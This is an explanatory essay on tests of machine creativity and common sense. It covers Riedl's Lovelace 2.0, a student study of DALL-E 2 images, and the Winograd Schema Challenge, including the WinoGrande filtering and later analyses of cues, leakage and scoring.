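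### Lovelace 2.0: writing to order

Riedl's own proposal, Lovelace 2.0, removes the designer from the test. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and constraints that it must meet. The constraints can be anything the evaluator can express in ordinary language. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is of the right type and meets every constraint. A referee who knows the field can veto a combination of type and constraints that would be unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator doesn't judge beauty, and the work doesn't have to be better than an unskilled amateur's.

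Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she has to save the world with help from a talking cat. He argued that such constraints make the test "Google-proof" and resistant to Chinese Room arguments. It is reasonable to call the test Google-proof, since a machine is unlikely to find an existing story that fits an evaluator's odd demands. But the constraints don't protect it from Chinese Room arguments, because if a program can write the story, Searle can follow the program by hand.

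To compare machines, Riedl has each evaluator set a series of challenges, the first with one constraint, the second with two and so on, until the machine fails. The machine's score is the average number of constraints at which it failed. If three evaluators see it fail at 4, 6 and 8 constraints, its score is (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but the machine passed only 3, 5 and 7, a mean of 5. The formula always gives one more than the mean he describes. This doesn't affect comparisons between machines, but the score is undefined if a machine never fails.

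The score also treats all constraints as equally difficult. A talking cat is easy to add to a story, whereas a ban on the letter "e" affects every word, and an evaluator who starts with the ban may see the machine fail immediately. Riedl recognised that measuring difficulty might need further work. He also set no score at which a machine would count as intelligent, so his test can rank machines but cannot establish that one has permanently passed.

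In 2014 Riedl judged that no existing story generator could pass, mainly because most needed someone to describe the story's world in advance. Bringsjord still said in 2022 that no machine could instantly turn a single sentence into a coherent, somewhat gripping 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism. Current language models do this routinely, and they can also write the story of the aliens and the cat.

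In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people rate 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models, without telling them which were which. The human stories averaged 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The machine stories scored significantly higher on two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and the human stories on none. A language model that rated the same stories gave every machine story full marks for creativity and preferred the machine stories on all eleven qualities. It would therefore be hard to replace the human evaluator in Riedl's test with an automatic one.

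But a good story can still ignore some of its instructions. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing Riedl's constraints. Its eight tasks include writing a story of at most five sentences that uses three given words, and solving programming problems without certain standard techniques. Among 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the large ones scored about 15 percent higher than smaller open models in creative writing and in logical reasoning, which included the programming. Neither study added constraints until a model failed, so neither yields a Lovelace 2.0 score. Such a score would be more informative now than in 2014, because machines can now include the talking cat and the score would show how many further demands they can meet.

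### Students judge DALL-E 2

Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, asked 46 master's students in Poland, all with a background in cognitive or computer science, to judge pictures by human artists and by AI. Most of the AI pictures came from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes images from written descriptions. Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not measure what the Lovelace Test measures.

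In one task, the students saw five pairs of pictures and correctly picked the AI's picture from each pair 75.2 percent of the time. While 93.5 percent could tell Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* from DALL-E 2's reworking of it, they did no better than chance when one picture was a Shiba Inu astronaut in the style of an old oil painting. They then judged three pictures one at a time and were right 46.4 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Only 21.7 percent recognised that AI had made a picture of a melancholy puppy in a diner in the style of Edward Hopper. As with Turing's game, the machine did better when judges had no human example to compare it with, though with so few pictures the results depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

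In an opening task, the students had rated two AI pictures about as highly as two human ones. Gajewska concluded that DALL-E can match the appeal of human paintings, but the evidence for that is weak. The best-liked of the four pictures, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, was made by AI but not by DALL-E 2. The only DALL-E 2 picture in the task scored 3.0 out of 5, significantly below the 3.4 of the human work paired with it. The DALL-E 2 pictures were also ones OpenAI had posted on social media, presumably because they had turned out well.

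The experiment tests whether people can tell AI pictures from human ones and whether they like the AI pictures as much. Neither question is part of the 2001 criterion, which would have required Gajewska to ask DALL-E 2's designers how the program produced the puppy. The experiment was not a Lovelace 2.0 test either, because the students set no constraints. Gajewska suggests running that test next by giving DALL-E and a person the same instructions and having a judge decide which picture meets them.

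## Winograd schemas: pronoun questions that seem to need common sense

In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made up of pronoun questions. Each question has a right answer that most adults find obvious, so the test doesn't need a judge, whereas Riedl's test needs a person to decide whether a story meets the constraints.

### Why replace conversation

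Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the full case in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They agreed with Turing that behaviour is what counts and, unlike Harnad, accepted typed English as a rich enough medium for showing intelligence. Like earlier critics, they objected to the conversation because judges can disagree about the verdict and because it rewards deception and evasion. Even "How tall are you?" forces a machine to invent a false identity.

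Questions with fixed answers avoid these problems, but they still have to require thought. Levesque and his co-authors considered the captcha, which asks people to read distorted digits, and rejected it because a program could learn to read digits without being able to do anything else. They liked another test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, but they found the meaning of "follows from" too unclear. After reading a sentence about the recovery of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, almost everyone would agree that the painting was worth more than $1,000, though the sentence doesn't strictly imply it.

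### What makes a schema

Levesque named his questions after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 work on language understanding contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Both versions have the same grammar, so readers must be drawing on what they know about councils, demonstrations and permits. The most famous schema is Levesque's own: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." "It" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase.

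Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give six conditions for a schema:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain the same kind of puzzle, with two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
4. Knowing which descriptions can apply to which nouns is not enough to find the answer.
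5. Counting which words tend to occur together is not enough either.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and readers understand them so easily that, ideally, they never notice the ambiguity.

The fourth condition rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative word. Pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. The fifth rules out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" as the alternative. Either vehicle could be going fast, but "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in print. Levesque and his co-authors repaired this pair by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

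The examiner draws one sentence at random from each pair. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun would choose the suitcase for both sentences in the trophy pair, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right about exactly one of them and has a 50 percent chance of being right about the one drawn. On a test of 50 questions, the length that Levesque and his co-authors suggested, such a rule has about a two in a billion chance of getting 45 or more right.

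The random draw doesn't help against a cue that uses the changed word. A program that links "fast" with racecars and "slow" with school buses gets both sentences right. The fourth and fifth conditions are meant to exclude such cues, but they are much harder to check than the first two. Kocijan and colleagues later admitted that nobody had settled which body of text to use to decide whether two words "tend to occur together".

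### Three schemas an hour, and one contest

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the schemas in the summer of 2010. He worked an hour a day for a month and produced about three an hour. Many promising sentences could not be made into schemas. One was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative to "foolish". The pair failed the fifth condition because people speak of foolish mistakes far more often than of foolish books. The collection grew to 150 schemas, and its stricter machine-readable version contains 285 sentences. Most researchers report results on the first 273.

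Nuance Communications, a speech-software company, offered $25,000 for a program that could pass. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz explained in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that writing new schemas for regular contests would be too much work, so they planned a qualifying round of pronoun problems taken mostly from published texts, such as "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." These problems have no partner sentence, so the 50 percent argument doesn't apply to them. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, the same organisers reported testing 108 such problems and 89 schemas on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91 percent of the time. They kept the 60 most reliable of each kind.

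The Winograd Schema Challenge was run only once, in July 2016 at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. According to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, four teams entered six systems, and a system needed at least 90 percent on 60 pronoun problems to reach the second round. The best score on the day was 48 percent. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had caused problems for one team's programs, and after the organisers corrected the files, two of these programs reached 58 percent, or 35 out of 60. Someone guessing between two answers would do at least that well about one time in eight. Since no system qualified, the organisers never held the second round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas.

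### From 58 to 90 percent

Levesque and his co-authors had expected success to come from programs that store everyday knowledge explicitly and reason with it. They wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it", but they thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics could tell a program when to switch its answer in Winograd's pair.

Researchers can use a language model to answer a Winograd schema by writing the sentence twice, once with each noun in place of the pronoun, and choosing the version the model rates as more likely. Models with only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of ordinary text, answered 63.7 percent of the 273 sentences correctly in 2018 and 70.7 percent in early 2019. Researchers then added fine-tuning, a second round of training on examples of the task itself. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 percent by fine-tuning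 Google's BERT on other pronoun problems, a method they described in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019).

The largest jump came from much more fine-tuning data. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid online workers to write pairs of sentences around randomly chosen topics, and had other workers discard any that were ambiguous or solvable by word association. This left about 53,000 questions. The researchers then wrote a program to find subtler patterns. They used RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to convert 47,000 of the questions into lists of numbers, then trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and tested each on the other questions. The program marked a question for removal if at least three-quarters of the classifiers tested on it answered correctly, and repeated the process until few such questions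 remained.

One pair that the program removed concerned William, who could climb only beginners' walls, and Jason, who climbed advanced ones. "He was very weak" points to William and "he was very strong" to Jason, so matching the unfavourable word with the unfavourable description gives the right answer. The filtered set had 12,282 questions. People answered 94 percent correctly and the best model 79.1 percent.

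Sakaguchi and his colleagues built WinoGrande to find out whether models that did well on schemas had really acquired common sense. They also released the questions they had filtered out, for use as extra training material. RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 90.1 percent on Levesque's original set. This essentially met the challenge by November 2019, since people had scored 92 percent on a large part of the same set. Models soon did well on WinoGrande too, with a fine-tuned model called UNICORN reaching 91.3 percent in 2021.

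### What the 90 percent was made of

Some of the original sentences had never met the conditions. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, showed three people only the clause containing the pronoun and the two possible answers. For 37 of the 273 sentences, all three saw a strong association with one answer and none with the other. For instance, someone who reads only "get it repaired" and must choose between a tree and a roof will choose the roof. One version of OpenAI's GPT-2 got 92 percent of these 37 sentences right but 66 percent of the sentences without such an association.

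The same researchers swapped the names in 131 sentences where doing so reversed the answer but still made sense, such as one about Emma not passing the ball to Janie. The GPT-2 model's score fell from 68 to 62 percent after the swap. It should have changed its answer every time, but did so only 63 percent of the time.

Word association cannot explain the later scores, though. A program that got all 37 of those sentences right and guessed the rest would average 57 percent. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues retrained the RoBERTa model that had scored about 90 percent. The retrained model scored 89.5 percent without the 37 sentences and 89.7 percent with them.

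Elazar and his colleagues had three other explanations for the high scores. One was that the scoring was too lenient. They proposed giving credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right, which lowered RoBERTa's score from 89.7 to 79.4 percent. Part of a fall this size comes simply from counting pairs instead of sentences. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 sentences right, and the sentences form 50 pairs. If its ten mistakes are in ten different pairs, it gets 40 pairs right, or 80 percent. If they are in only five pairs, it gets 45 right, or 90 percent. In general, a model that gets a share *s* of the sentences right, where *s* is at least half, gets between 2*s* − 1 and *s* of the pairs right.

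RoBERTa's score on pairs was the lowest possible given its score on sentences. It got 28 of the 272 paired sentences wrong and failed 28 of the 136 pairs, so every mistake fell in a different pair. In each of those pairs it must have picked the same noun both times. In the other 108 pairs it switched correctly, which no rule that ignores the changed word could do. People who get 92 percent of sentences right must get at least 84 percent of pairs right, so the model trails them by about 2 percentage points on sentences but by more than 4 on pairs.

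A second explanation was that the sentences still contained cues. Elazar and his colleagues tested the model on sentences with so much removed that they should have been unanswerable. In one version they deleted the two nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

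| What the model saw | Original set, single sentences | Original set, pairs | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 58.5% |
| Sentence without the two nouns | 60.7% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 22.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The original set clearly contained usable cues, and WinoGrande contained fewer. But the model did about twice as well on pairs of whole sentences as on the shortened pairs, so most of its success depended on the words the researchers had removed.

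The third explanation was leakage, by which Elazar and his colleagues mainly meant that models pick up the necessary facts during fine-tuning. In one original schema, a ball crashes through a table, and the question is whether the ball or the table was made of steel. A WinoGrande training question happens to include the statement that a steel property is harder than a wooden one. A model might learn from this that steel is hard without learning anything about styrofoam, which replaces steel in the schema's other version.

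To test models without fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the pronoun with the right noun and had the model choose the word that differs between the paired sentences, such as whether a trophy that doesn't fit is too large or too small. On WinoGrande the best model got 21 percent of pairs right, which is below chance, and the researchers concluded that most of the models' success came from fine-tuning. That conclusion is too strong, because the same model got 58 percent of the original pairs right, and 55 percent after the researchers removed the word-association sentences. They set these results aside because the original set contained cues. OpenAI's GPT-3 had also answered 88.3 percent of the 273 original sentences correctly in 2020 without fine-tuning.

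GPT-3's score raises the more familiar problem of leakage, because its training text included some of the test questions. According to counts cited in *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58 percent of the original schema sentences, and The Pile, another collection, contains about 30 percent. RoBERTa may have memorised the trophy pair, since it solved the pair even when given only "because it is too large" and its partner phrase. Levesque and his co-authors had foreseen the danger in 2012, when they called the schemas "Google-proof" on the assumption that nobody had posted the answers on the web. They published more than 100 schemas with answers, including some in that paper.

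### Hofstadter's warning and the proposers' verdict

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had predicted much of this. In February 2011 he wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without addressing the problem of understanding. He admired Winograd's sentence but considered it "one type of example among thousands of types". Eduard Hovy, a language-processing researcher, predicted the same year that a smart graduate student could find a way to solve the schemas. Charles Ortiz, later one of the contest's organisers, suggested in 2013 that systems should also have to explain their answers. The proposers left this out because they saw no clear way to mark an explanation.

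By 2022 Davis and Morgenstern, who had co-written the 2012 paper, had joined Kocijan in conceding that the critics were right. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* they wrote that the questions were easy for people to answer and easy to mark, but that answering them correctly did not show that a machine had common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out the pronoun because people use it to do so. The schemas also tested a narrow range of reasoning. Only one involved reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs, and none involved ethical choices.

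They also gave a stronger reason. A model fine-tuned on pronoun questions might use the fact that small things fit into large containers to answer those questions, but be unable to use it for anything else, such as packing a box. This is a good objection to the RoBERTa result, since fine-tuning had trained that model only to choose between two nouns. It has less force against a general-purpose language model, because people can also ask that model how to pack the box. If it gives sensible answers there too, the schemas are only a small part of the evidence. Kocijan and his colleagues thought that the general models of their day often failed such questions, which may not be true of later models. Their point that a high score on schemas isn't enough by itself doesn't depend on which models they had in mind.

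In the more recent *WinoWhat*, Gevers and her colleagues reworded WinoGrande questions so that the blank came at the end of the sentence, and tested ten models released between 2022 and 2024. All ten did worse on the reworded questions, by 6 to 12 percentage points. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78 to 70 percent, and the smallest from 69 to 58. Memorisation explained little of the models' success on WinoGrande. Earlier work had found only about 1 percent of these questions online, a far smaller share than for the original schemas.

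The fall resembles the one that Trichelair and his colleagues found when they swapped names, since a harmless change to the sentence again lowered the scores, but it may come partly from a change in scoring. For the original questions, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the words after the blank. For the reworded ones, they measured the probability of the answer itself, and this second method can favour whichever noun is shorter or more common. The scoring method can make a large difference. The largest version of Google's Gemma 2 got 66 percent on the original questions in this experiment, while its makers had reported 83.7 percent on WinoGrande. That gap is wider than any of the falls that Gevers and her colleagues found, though the makers may have used a different part of the set.

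These models are also much weaker than those of late 2026, so we can't tell from their results whether current models still do worse when questions are reworded. Even GPT-4, from 2023, scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples. A higher score today would mean little, because the test is imperfect. Gevers and her colleagues threw out 82 of its 1,267 validation questions for bad grammar, associations that gave away the answer and other faults, and people score only 94 percent.

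A better check would use new schemas that no model has seen and score the two halves of each as a pair. Davis wrote another 60 in 2015 for the contest's second round, and they were still unpublished in 2022. If they have stayed off the web, they could be used to test current models this way.
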